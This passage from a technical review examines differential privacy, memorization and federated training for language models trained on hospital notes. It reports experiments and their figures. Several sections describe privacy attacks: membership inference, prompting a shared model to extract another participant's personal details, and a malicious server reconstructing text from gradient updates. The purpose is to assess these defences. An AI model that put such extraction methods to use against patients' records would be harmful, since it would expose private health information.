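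The same team also asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the 200 answers matched real people whom the researchers could find online. This evidence is weaker because the two matches may be the same answer given twice. The prompts combined six templates with ten names, so at most 60 were different, and the model always gave its most probable answer.

Noor and colleagues found that DP-SGD in fine-tuning protected repeated details far better than the formal bound would suggest. At ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any planted address or number, even at 50 copies. The result was the same when the researchers sampled ten answers per prompt, and when they tested ε = 3 and ε = 8 with 1, 10 and 50 copies. By the generic conversion, 50 copies at ε = 5 give a group ε of 250, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

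One reason may be that the noise also weakened ordinary learning. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the private version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 47%, compared with 81% for the version with clipping alone. VaultGemma fell from 64% to 32%, which is no better than guessing among the three answers. A model that learns little from its training data also has less chance to memorize it. The tests covered only small models trained with LoRA, and the team warns that stronger attacks might still succeed.

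Pretraining and fine-tuning probably also gave different results because the number of copies differed. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times in 13 trillion tokens, far more than the 50 copies in the fine-tuning experiment.

Private pretraining also does not protect data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it reproduced 46% of the details that had 50 copies. A hospital that started from VaultGemma would still need to fine-tune with DP to protect its own notes.

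### From notes to patients

For web text, a sequence may be the only practical privacy unit. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They recommend protecting each user instead when developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

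In a hospital corpus, a fact can appear in many sequences because many patients share it or because clinicians copied it through one patient's chart. Note-level DP does not distinguish these cases. It would treat Ms. Dallimore's lithium, copied through 14 of her notes, as a fact with 14 separate sources.

The family-practice collection has about 14 notes per patient. If a developer trained on it with ε = 2 per note, the generic bound for an average patient would be ε = 28. With δ at VaultGemma's level, the bound on δ would exceed 1, so it would guarantee nothing. Using 1,024-token sequences as the unit instead of notes would make the problem worse, because an average patient's notes fill about 36 of them.

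| Unit with ε = 2 | Units per average patient | Generic bound on ε for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024-token sequence | 36 | 72 |
| Note | 14 | 28 |
| Patient | 1 | 2 |

These are averages, so people with long illnesses and many notes would have the weakest protection. Only 3.9% of the patients Ronaghi and colleagues included had a single visit, so the note-level figure would be roughly accurate for very few people.

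A developer can reduce this problem by keeping at most k notes per patient and adding enough noise to protect a group of that size. Chua and colleagues compare this approach with user-wise DP-SGD, which makes the person the privacy unit. For a hospital, each step would work like this:

1. Sample a batch of patients.
2. Pick several notes, or random stretches of text, from each patient's chart.
3. Average the gradients for each patient and clip that average to length C.
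4. Add the patients' clipped averages together, add noise and update the model.

With patient-level clipping, Ms. Dallimore's chart can change the summed gradient by at most C in any step, however many of her notes mention the lithium. Note-level clipping would let each of her 14 notes change it by up to C. Patient-level accounting covers both repeated training passes over her chart and repeated text within it. It doesn't cover information about her in someone else's chart, such as a note in her daughter's chart that lists a mother with bipolar disorder.

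The team tested both approaches on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model with LoRA. One dataset was the Enron email archive, with each sender as a unit. Senders had 13 emails on average, close to the family-practice figure, but half had two or fewer and one had 5,049. The best perplexity at ε = 1 was 33.4 with user-wise DP-SGD and 33.5 with capped contributions, and at ε = 8 it was 28.3 and 28.5. User-wise training without noise reached 18.6, so noise raised perplexity far more than the choice of method did.

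User-wise training suits long charts because the developer does not have to discard any text beforehand. Using more text per person generally helped, and random stretches of a person's combined text worked best. With capped contributions, fewer records per person worked better at low ε, because each extra record required more noise. Chua and colleagues also examined a theoretically better algorithm that adds less noise when different people's gradients are similar. In their data, the gradients would have had to be about ten times closer together for the algorithm to help.

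### Why small corpora need more noise

DP-SGD's protection comes partly from uncertainty about which examples are in each batch. The sampling probability q = B / N was about 0.00004 for VaultGemma. The hospital's billion tokens fill about a million sequences, so a batch of the same size would include more than half the corpus at every step. Over 100,000 steps, each sequence would take part about 53,000 times instead of four, and keeping ε at 2 would require much more noise.

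The hospital could instead keep q at VaultGemma's level by using smaller batches of about 40 sequences. The noise does not shrink with the batch, so after averaging it would be about 13,000 times as large in each update. If the privacy unit were the patient, a collection with 26,948 patients would have about one patient per batch.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this cost with the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. Larger batches lower the ratio, but the gain shrinks as q rises because the accounting requires a larger σ. The batch size at which the gain starts to shrink is roughly proportional to N × √(ε/T), so with a tenth as many people in the corpus, it is about a tenth as large.

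The team trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to predict hidden words, with 18 noise levels and a baseline without noise. They used these runs to estimate the lowest loss a developer could reach for a given ε and number of people, with δ fixed at 10⁻⁸.

| People in the data | Loss at ε = 1 | Loss at ε = 4 | Loss at ε = 16 | Best model size at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.6 million parameters |
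| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 19 million |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 49 million |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 330 million |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 330 million |

At ε = 4, the model assigns the typical hidden word a probability of about 0.29 with a billion people in the data and about 0.001 with 100,000. Up to 100 million people, a dataset one-tenth the size needs roughly 16 times the ε to reach a similar loss. With a billion people, strong privacy adds little to the loss, which falls by only 0.14 when ε rises from 1 to 16.

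McKenna and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, extra compute barely lowered the loss unless ε or the amount of data also grew. The best private models were also at least ten times smaller than the usual scaling rules recommend. The researchers suggest that training a billion-parameter model well from scratch takes data from about a billion people at ε of about 10. VaultGemma's team used a revised version of McKenna and colleagues' scaling laws to plan its run, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

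For a hospital, the table is optimistic because its assumptions best fit a setting in which each person supplies an endless stream of new text, while an average patient in the family-practice collection has about 37,000 tokens. It is also pessimistic because the models started from random parameters. Fine-tuning an existing model usually gives a better balance of privacy and performance, as McKenna and colleagues acknowledge, but their laws do not cover it.

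## What differential privacy costs when data are scarce

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, and in a small corpus many useful facts occur in only one record. A hospital may have treated only one patient with a rare disease. Under a strong privacy guarantee, the model learns almost nothing from that patient's notes, so it will probably fail to recognize the disease in the next patient who has it.

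### Why a model may need to memorize rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) showed that some of this loss is unavoidable. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as the species in a collection of bird photographs. Many subpopulations are rare, and the learning algorithm doesn't know in advance how rare each one is. It often can't label members of a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one of them.

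Suppose a hospital trains a model on 27,000 patients, each with one main diagnosis, and 1,000 diagnoses appear exactly once. Unknown to the developer, half of these diagnoses occur in one person in 27,000 and the other half in one person in a million. Among the next 27,000 patients, about 500 will have a diagnosis from the first group and about 14 will have one from the second. A model that learned nothing from single examples could miss all 514, or 1.9% of patients. It would lose little by ignoring the 500 rarest diagnoses, but one example of each diagnosis isn't enough to identify them. To diagnose the 500 patients in the first group, the model has to memorize all 1,000 single examples.

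The loss of accuracy from differential privacy depends on how many subpopulations have a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the dataset. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples from 50,000 possible kinds, where the kth most common kind is 1/k as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

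Feldman counts an example's label as memorized if the chance that a model gives that label is much higher after training on the full dataset than after training on everything except that example. This is a narrower meaning than reproducing text. A hospital model would need to link a pattern of symptoms to a rare disease, but the argument doesn't imply that it must also store the patient's birth date.

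Differential privacy directly limits this difference. Suppose a model trained without the one patient's record would name the rare disease in 0.1% of cases with those symptoms. If the record is the privacy unit, training on it can raise that share to at most about 0.7% at ε = 2 and 40% at ε = 6. Extra passes over the record don't raise these limits, because the guarantee covers every pass.

The rule that makes a model memorize useful rare cases also makes it memorize mistakes. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, point out that, during training, a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a useful example of a rare group. The algorithm would therefore treat a misdiagnosis that appears in one chart and a correct diagnosis of a rare disease as equally worth memorizing.

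If the argument is right, removing a few training examples from a rare group should lower accuracy on some test examples from the same group and leave unrelated ones unaffected. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman and Zhang confirmed the theory for image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. It measured memorization with influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change without a given training example, and the survey counts it as further support.

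### More patients reduce the need, but more passes do not

A model may also have to store details unrelated to the label. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measure this as the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about their shared pattern. In their simplest problem, a model gets n examples from one cluster, each described by d numbers, and must decide whether a new point belongs to that cluster. They set the noise so that one example is just enough to learn from.

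With a single example, any accurate method must store on the order of d bits about it. With n examples, the total falls to about d/n. If d is 10,000 and constant factors are ignored, the method must store 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 bits for ten, or 100 bits per example. In a second problem, where fixed values of certain features define the cluster, the total falls much faster, to about d/2²ⁿ, which is around 10 bits for five examples with the same d.

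Clinical text doesn't follow these simple distributions, so a hospital can't use the figures to work out how many patients it needs. The direction of the result still matters for a scarce corpus, because n counts independent examples. Ten passes over one patient's note count as one example, and 14 notes copied forward through one chart count as little more than one. Upsampling therefore can't reduce the memorization that accuracy on a rare disease requires. Feldman and colleagues conclude that, in their first problem, only more data can reduce it without losing accuracy.

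*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) found a related pattern in a linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 10,000 features. Once the model fit its training data almost perfectly, its error on a feature that appeared once was slightly larger than the noise in the data. Its error could be smaller on features that appeared more often.

### Four ways to train on discharge summaries

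Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, measured the cost on hospital text. They trained models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, using 44,778 notes for training and 5,586 for testing. The task covered the 50 most common codes, and a note had 4.5 of them on average. Every method ended with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 classifier adapted with LoRA:

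1. In direct training, the classifier learned from the real notes with DP-SGD.
2. For synthetic notes, the team trained a three-billion-parameter generator with DP-SGD to write a note for a given set of codes. The classifier then trained on 44,778 generated notes without further noise.
3. For distillation, the team trained two three-billion-parameter "teachers" with DP-SGD, each with half the privacy budget. One wrote synthetic notes and the other scored each code for them. The classifier, or "student", learned to match those scores.
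4. In the comparison run, the classifier learned from the real notes without DP.

Synthetic notes and distillation appeal to a developer who wants to repeat a scarce corpus, because anything computed from a DP model's outputs keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. Once the developer has trained the generator and the teachers, the student can make any number of passes over the generated notes without weakening the guarantee for the real ones.

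The table shows micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all codes and notes into one F1 score.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| No DP | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 |

The best private model reached 63% of the ordinary model's score. This percentage makes the private model look better than it was, because assigning all 50 codes to every note would score about 0.17. Private models also assigned many codes that didn't apply. At ε = 6, distillation got 21.6% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, compared with 9.9% without DP. Only about 9% of the decisions should have been "yes", so most of the distilled model's errors must have been wrongly assigned codes.

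At ε = 2, direct training did best, probably because each teacher in the distillation pipeline had a budget of only ε = 1. With a larger budget, the teachers learned more and distillation did better than direct training. Distillation took 38 to 49 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 to 10 hours for direct training and 3 hours for training without DP. The extra time is needed only during training, because the student was as accurate as the larger teacher and nearly three times as fast.

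Training on synthetic notes did not work better under a weaker privacy guarantee. Dufour and Duncan attribute this to the generator, which they say failed to reproduce the variety of real summaries. But the distilled model was also trained on synthetic notes, from a generator with half the privacy budget, and it did much better at ε = 6. The labels probably explain much of the difference. In the synthetic pipeline, the label is the set of codes the generator was asked to write about, and a noisy generator may produce a note that doesn't match them. In distillation, the labels are the second teacher's scores for the note the generator actually wrote.

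The test's design limits how well its scores apply to a hospital. The team kept only the first 512 tokens of each note, about 17% of the average length, which may have removed much of the evidence for the diagnoses. That probably lowered all the scores, but its effect on the gap between them is unknown. Each result comes from one run, so distillation's lead over direct training at ε = 6 could be partly due to chance. Accuracy fell a great deal even on the common codes, and the test left out rare ones, where, by Feldman's argument, the losses should be largest.

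The team also split the data by hospital admission, so a patient with two admissions could have one in the training set and the other in the test set. The ordinary model could do well on a test note by using chronic conditions it had memorized from the same patient's training note. A private model is less able to do this, so the split may exaggerate how much privacy hurts performance. The split also means that the ε guarantee covers a single note, so it is weaker for a patient with several admissions.

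### Why the membership attack found so little

Dufour and Duncan ran a membership inference attack on every model, using the model's confidence and loss on each note. The AUROC was between 0.485 and 0.512 for the private models and only 0.565 for the ordinary one. Taken at face value, these results mean the hospital would give up more than a third of its coding score to prevent very little leakage.

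The low figure has other explanations. The target was a classifier that outputs 50 code scores, so nobody could prompt it to continue a note. LoRA trained only about half a million of its parameters, and the team stopped training early. Splitting the data by admission also pulls the result toward chance, because some notes outside the training set belong to patients who also have notes in it.

A stronger attack on a text-generating model gives a very different result. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, fine-tuned the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on a public collection of clinical notes. Their attack selects the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probability, then counts how many are more probable than under the original model. It had an AUROC of 0.87 and identified 42.5% of the training notes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other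 notes. On a collection of synthetic clinical notes, its AUROC was 0.73. The attacker needs token probabilities and a copy of the original model, which anyone can download if the model is open.

An attack can also fail on a model that has clearly overfitted. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on online conversations between patients and doctors. Bhujel deliberately overfitted one version by training it for 20 epochs, and its perplexity on held-out answers rose to 199, ten times that of the ordinary version. Six membership attacks on the overfitted model scored only between 0.505 and 0.531. Since these attacks failed on a model built to be vulnerable, their near-chance scores on the DP models are weak evidence of protection.

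Attack results are also little help in choosing ε. When Jawad and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model with ε = 100, a guarantee too weak to mean much, the AUROC of their attack fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Dufour and Duncan found no trend between ε = 2 and ε = 6, and Noor and colleagues found almost none between 3 and 8. A developer who relied on attacks to choose ε would pick the weakest guarantee, since accuracy usually improves with ε and the attack score barely changes.

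### Who and what loses most accuracy

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, found that DP reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented classes and groups. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021) tested private models in health care, on chest X-rays and predictions of death in hospital. It reported steep losses in performance and found that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the models' predictions. According to Feldman, this pattern arises because a small group contributes more cases that appear only once, and a private model can't learn from those.

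Results on discharge summaries partly support the idea that differential privacy (DP) reduces performance more when data are scarce. F1 for hypertension, the most common code, fell from 0.73 without DP to 0.59 with synthetic notes at ε = 6. For acid reflux, which had less than a third as many training notes, it fell from 0.53 to 0.23. The decline was less regular for the other methods, and all ten codes with published scores had more than 5,000 training notes.

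Losing rare facts can also lead a model to make things up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Some were articles on AI products or scientific topics that Wikipedia had added after GPT-J's training data ended. The team then asked the model to write an article on each of these topics, split its articles into single claims and measured the share that the Wikipedia articles supported.

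| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added only four or five points, and DP removed most of that gain. Human reviewers checked a sample of articles on AI topics. Among those that had scored well, the source supported 54% of the claims without DP and 32% at ε = 16. The private models spread their probabilities over more candidate words, and when they had failed to learn a fact, they often wrote something false instead of leaving it out.

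On many topics, the private model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made fewer correct claims. A hospital that judged a private model by its perplexity on held-out notes could therefore miss an increase in invented drug names or diagnoses.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, one appearance per epoch was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 appearances per epoch, or 900 in all. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts even at that rate. The training set contained only 30 facts, so a larger corpus might allow less noise at the same ε. But a drug reaction recorded in two or three of a hospital's patients would appear far fewer than 60 times per epoch.

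### Experiments that found little or no loss

Other clinical experiments found much smaller losses, partly because of their tasks. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained small BERT-type models, of 11 to 42 million parameters, to detect 14 findings in 20,883 chest X-ray reports. At ε = 10, the best model had a weighted F1 of 0.89. The same kind of model scored 0.90 with LoRA and no DP, and 0.96 when the team trained all its parameters. By these figures, restricting training to LoRA lowered F1 by 0.06, six times as much as the noise did.

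A model can learn this task without relying much on any single patient's record, because radiology reports usually state findings outright and each finding recurs in many reports. The weighted F1 also gives credit for correctly marking a finding as absent, which is the answer in most cases, and another model produced the labels. The team helpfully merged all of a patient's reports into one training example, which brings the privacy unit close to the patient.

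The reported ε is less certain. The team sets the noise multiplier at 1.25/ε regardless of the number of training steps, which gives 0.125 at ε = 10. In the fact-learning experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, a multiplier of 0.1 corresponded to an ε of 1,311 and one of 0.3 to an ε of 108. The settings differ, so these figures don't transfer exactly. But if the team actually used the noise given by its formula, the real guarantee is probably much weaker than ε = 10, and the small loss of accuracy is little evidence of how strong privacy would affect accuracy.

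In the medical dialogue experiment, the size of the loss depends on the measure. Bhujel applied DP to each stage of training, including the preference training that makes a model's answers more like a physician's. Word overlap with the real doctors' replies scored 0.163 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.154 after DP fine-tuning at ε = 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 500 yes/no/maybe research questions, the whole benefit of fine-tuning disappeared with DP.

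| Model | All questions | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 64.2% | 83.3% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 1 | 55.4% | 97.5% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 7 | 55.0% | 95.3% | 5.8% |

The model already answered "yes" almost every time before any fine-tuning (first row). This suggests that the private models' habit of answering "yes" is not a side effect of the noise, although Bhujel describes it as one. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected the habit, and DP prevented most of that correction. Raising ε from 1 to 7 made almost no difference.

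The most optimistic claim is that DP can improve a model. In *LLM-CEG*, Mivule (2026) fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, on 300 invented sentences about patients. Every sentence followed the same template, with a name, an age, a diagnosis and a drug. After ten epochs without DP, the model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences was 180. With DP, it was between 120 and 122, whether ε was 0.5, 2 or 8. Mivule concludes that the noise acts as a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely.

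This shows that the noise protected skills the model already had. The 50 test sentences contained no clinical text, so they can't show whether the model learned anything from the patients. The strictest version's final training loss was 6.08, compared with 0.15 without DP, which suggests that it learned very little. At those losses, the typical next token had a probability of about 0.2% instead of 86%. A developer could also have protected the model's general skills by stopping earlier or mixing in general text, as in upsampling.

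Clipping seems to cause little of the accuracy loss. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, clipping without noise raised accuracy on sentence inference for three of the four models, and for Gemma 3 1B it went from 75% to 78%. Adding noise for ε = 5 then lowered it to 58%. The loss from noise varied a good deal between models. Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four, fell from 86% to 74%, a much smaller drop than Llama 3.2 1B's.

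### How public pretraining lowers the cost

All these clinical teams started from a model pretrained on public text. Pretraining teaches the model English and a good deal of medicine without using any privacy budget, so private training has to change the model less. Ramesh and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by repeating their fact-learning experiment on a GPT-2 with random starting parameters. It learned facts only at the weakest privacy setting, ε = 1,311, while the pretrained version still learned some at ε = 30. GPT-J's knowledge of older Wikipedia articles was also about as good after fine-tuning with DP as after ordinary fine-tuning.

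VaultGemma lacks this advantage because its pretraining was differentially private. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it at ε = 5 to sort news stories into four topics, it scored 48%, compared with 75% to 83% for the three models with ordinary pretraining. When they fine-tuned it without DP, it nearly matched the other three.

Public text can also make it unnecessary to memorize a patient. Feldman's argument applies only when the rest of the data don't reveal the right label. If published case reports describe a rare disease well, the model can learn about it without the hospital's one patient, so hiding that patient with differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly.

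Public pretraining helps only where public text covers what the hospital wants the model to learn. Jiang and colleagues found that a general model nearly matched one trained on hospital notes at predicting death, but did worse at predicting outcomes such as readmission. Scarce notes are most valuable for tasks like readmission, where public pretraining helps least. The Wikipedia results fit this pattern. At ε = 8, fine-tuning raised accuracy slightly on science topics, many of which were probably covered by other sources in GPT-J's training data. Accuracy fell slightly, perhaps by chance, on AI products that didn't exist when that data ended.

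"Public" text may still be private to the person it describes. A patient might have posted their history on a forum, or someone might have leaked it. DP fine-tuning does not protect such text. Ramesh and colleagues add that overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data invalidates the guarantee and makes private training look better than it is. They chose GPT-J because its training data are open and end in 2020, which let them exclude any overlap.

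A hospital can't make that check if it starts from a model whose training data are unpublished. The same doubt applies to Bhujel's results, because the patient conversations come from a public dataset that Llama 3 may have trained on before the experiment. If it did, the private model had less to learn, and the membership attacks had a smaller difference to detect, than they would with notes that had never left a hospital.

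## Federated training across institutions

Training on more patients would let a developer make fewer passes over each record and add less noise for the same level of differential privacy. But hospitals can rarely pool their notes, so in federated training they exchange model parameters instead, usually through a central server.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round works like this:

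1. The server sends every hospital a copy of the current model. After the first round, this copy contains whatever the model has memorized from all the hospitals, so each of them can prompt it for the others' text.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own notes, for part of a pass, one pass or several. Nobody outside the hospital sees the notes.
3. Each hospital sends back its changed parameters, or only the changes, known as its update. The server sees every hospital's update separately.
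4. The server averages the parameters and starts the next round with the result.

The server normally weights each hospital by its share of the training data. Suppose three hospitals have 600, 300 and 100 million tokens, and one parameter starts the round at 0.50. Local training moves it to 0.56 at the first hospital, leaves it at 0.50 at the second and moves it to 0.40 at the third. The new value is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.526. The parameter increases overall, even though the largest local change was the decrease at the smallest hospital.

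After the last round, every hospital has the final model, and so does anyone to whom they release it.

### Fewer passes over each record

Suppose a hospital has 100 million tokens of notes and wants to train its model on a billion tokens of clinical text. Training alone, it must make ten passes over its notes. Ten hospitals of the same size training together have a billion tokens, so they need only one pass. If a sentence about Ms. Dallimore's lithium appears in 14 of her notes, the model would train on it 14 times instead of 140.

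Under the discount formula for repeated text, with a constant of 15.4, ten passes over one hospital's 100 million tokens are equivalent to about 780 million fresh tokens. If ten hospitals of that size trained a model together, one pass over their combined billion tokens would provide about 28% more effective data and cut the repetition of each record by 90%, provided that other hospitals' notes are as useful as a hospital's own. It would also put ten times as many patients' records into training. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

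The benefit disappears if the hospitals use the extra text to train for longer. If each of the ten still makes ten passes, the model trains on 10 billion tokens, with every record repeated as often as before. Many federated experiments work this way because each hospital makes a full pass in every round. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* by splitting a single pass across the rounds. With ten rounds, each hospital trained on a tenth of its data per round.

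None of the federated studies discussed here tests the arithmetic directly, which would require keeping the total number of clinical tokens fixed, adding hospitals and measuring how much text someone could extract. Burkhart and colleagues measured how well their models predicted patients' outcomes, while the teams that measured memorization did not vary the number of hospitals.

Federation also makes deduplication harder. A referral letter may be in two hospitals' records, but neither hospital can detect the duplicate without comparing text across institutions.

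### What the shared model memorizes

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested how memorization grows from round to round. They simulated three institutions, each with a different set of medical questions and answers, and divided 1,304 clinical records about 296 patients among them. They included 30% of the records ten times each. Each institution made one pass over its data per round for five rounds, so the models trained 5 times on most records and 50 times on the duplicated ones. They then prompted each model with up to 500 tokens of a record and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly.

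Memorization rose with every round. After full fine-tuning, the federated models mostly memorized less than models trained on the pooled data, but the team still calls the rates "alarmingly high". Llama 2 7B memorized slightly more under federation, which the team suggests may be because each institution used its own learning rate.

In the same experiment, full fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on medical benchmarks from 54.1% after the first round to 57.8% after the fifth, and that of the 1B version from 42.5% to 44.5%. The extra rounds also made more patient text extractable. The benchmarks resemble the question sets, so the scores don't show what the models learned from the clinical records.

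LoRA cut memorization by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. It also lets hospitals in a federation exchange only the small added matrices. But its protection against memorization depends on the rank of those matrices. The table shows how many records Llama 3.2 3B reproduced when the team trained it with LoRA on the pooled data.

| LoRA rank | Records included once | Records included ten times | Benchmark accuracy |
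|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% | 53.0% |

At rank 64, the model was no more accurate than at rank 16, but it reproduced about 70 times as many of the duplicated records. A federation would see little of this difference if it tested only records included once.

Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that federated training did not clearly reduce memorization compared with pooled training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for three rounds across three participants. On real conversations between patients and doctors, 4.0% of prompts led the federated model to produce text resembling some training example, compared with 3.4% for the pooled model. On summaries of scientific abstracts,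 the rates were 0.43% for the federated model and 0.56% for the pooled model. The number of rounds made no noticeable difference.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from their measure, a plagiarism detector that also counts paraphrases and shared ideas and flags matches as short as 50 characters. One published match is a phrase about high blood pressure, high cholesterol and triglycerides, which any medical model might write. If much of the measured overlap is common wording, it would not change much with the number of passes or the training method. The exact 50-token test is better evidence about individual records, and it supports the finding that federation usually reduces memorization without preventing it.

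### Extraction by another participant

A participant can attack the shared model without breaking the federation's rules. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with Chinese court documents, which contain many names, addresses and birth dates. They divided the documents among five participants and fine-tuned several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA for ten rounds of FedAvg.

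The attacker had only its own documents and the shared model. It tried to extract 8,870 personal details that appeared in another participant's documents but not in its own. It collected the 50 tokens before each personal detail in its own documents, which gave 71,006 prompts, and sampled 15 answers to each.

The attack recovered 20% to 31% of these details, depending on the model. With about three million prompts, it recovered 56.2% from Qwen1-8B, and 56.6% after the attacker fine-tuned the model on its own data to strengthen the link between contexts and personal details. At that scale, the attacker found one new detail for roughly every 9,000 answers. Names, addresses and birthdays were the easiest to recover. The attack recovered no medication records, partly because the test required an exact match.

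These rates are weak evidence of leakage between participants. Hu and colleagues' attack recovered 2,566 of the details from Baichuan2-7B before any federated training and 2,568 afterwards. For Qwen1-8B, the figures were 2,319 and 2,483. The attack recovered 407 details from Baichuan2-7B only after training, and the team argues that these must come from the federation. But it also recovered 405 details only before training, so chance differences between samples could explain both groups.

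Replacing the labelled personal details with asterisks before training barely helped either, lowering the share recovered from Qwen1-8B from 22.9% to 22.7%. The team suspects that the models had already trained on these public documents. To check, it tested OLMo 2 7B and Llama 2 7B, which it says were not pretrained on Chinese legal text, and recovered 23.0% and 26.4% after one round. Without the same test before fine-tuning, these figures don't rule out lucky guesses. A model that generates a million plausible names and dates will produce many real ones by chance, and an attacker can't tell from an exact match whose birthday it is.

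A separate test gave the attacker the true opening of each training text. The federated models reproduced the continuations less closely than models trained on pooled data, but more closely than untrained ones, which matches the results on clinical records. This test is the more relevant one for a hospital because appointment details supply the opening of a note. Every participating hospital has the model needed for such an attack.

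### Reconstructing text from updates

The server can also attack a hospital's update before averaging it with the others. The text in a training batch determines the gradient, so an attacker can try to reconstruct the text from the gradient, a method called gradient inversion.

The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes early attacks that start with invented text, compute its gradient, and adjust the text until that gradient matches the real one. One such attack recovered up to half of the original tokens on average from small language models. A later method, DAGER, uses the structure of the attention layers to test which words in the vocabulary could have contributed to the gradient. According to *SOMP* (2026), DAGER can reconstruct whole batches of text exactly, though existing attacks on text have had serious trouble scaling.

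*TIGER* (2026) distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules and studies the updates it receives, from a malicious one, which alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. A malicious server can extract much more, but the hospitals may detect the change if they inspect the model.

Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, tested a malicious server on clinical text. The server inserted an extra layer that separated the traces of individual tokens, then exactly reconstructed 31% to 44% of 32-token sequences from batches of 64 to 256 sequences. Larger batches lowered this rate only a little, for example from 42.1% at a batch size of 64 to 37.3% at 256 on discharge summaries with a GPT-2 tokenizer.

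The team presents these figures as a worst case. The model had only 13.4 million parameters, and the federation had no defenses. The inserted layer added about 1.4% to the model's size, so hospitals could have detected it by counting the parameters.

The batches were also small compared with a hospital's training run. A batch of 256 such sequences holds 8,192 tokens, or about three family-practice notes. A hospital that makes a full pass over 100 million tokens before reporting back sends the combined effect of about 12,000 batches of that size, and recovering text from that is much harder.

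Increasing the batch size is not a reliable defense, however. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) found that DAGER remained strong on GPT-2 as batches grew, though it weakened on BERT. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) altered the model to recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred examples from image and tabular data. Without altering it, they recovered 94% to 100% of batches of up to 128 images. Their attack uses the gradient of a single batch, and they did not test it on text.

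Repetition also gives the server more chances to recover private text. If a hospital trains on the same notes in each of ten rounds, the server receives ten updates that depend on them.

### Hiding the updates with secure aggregation

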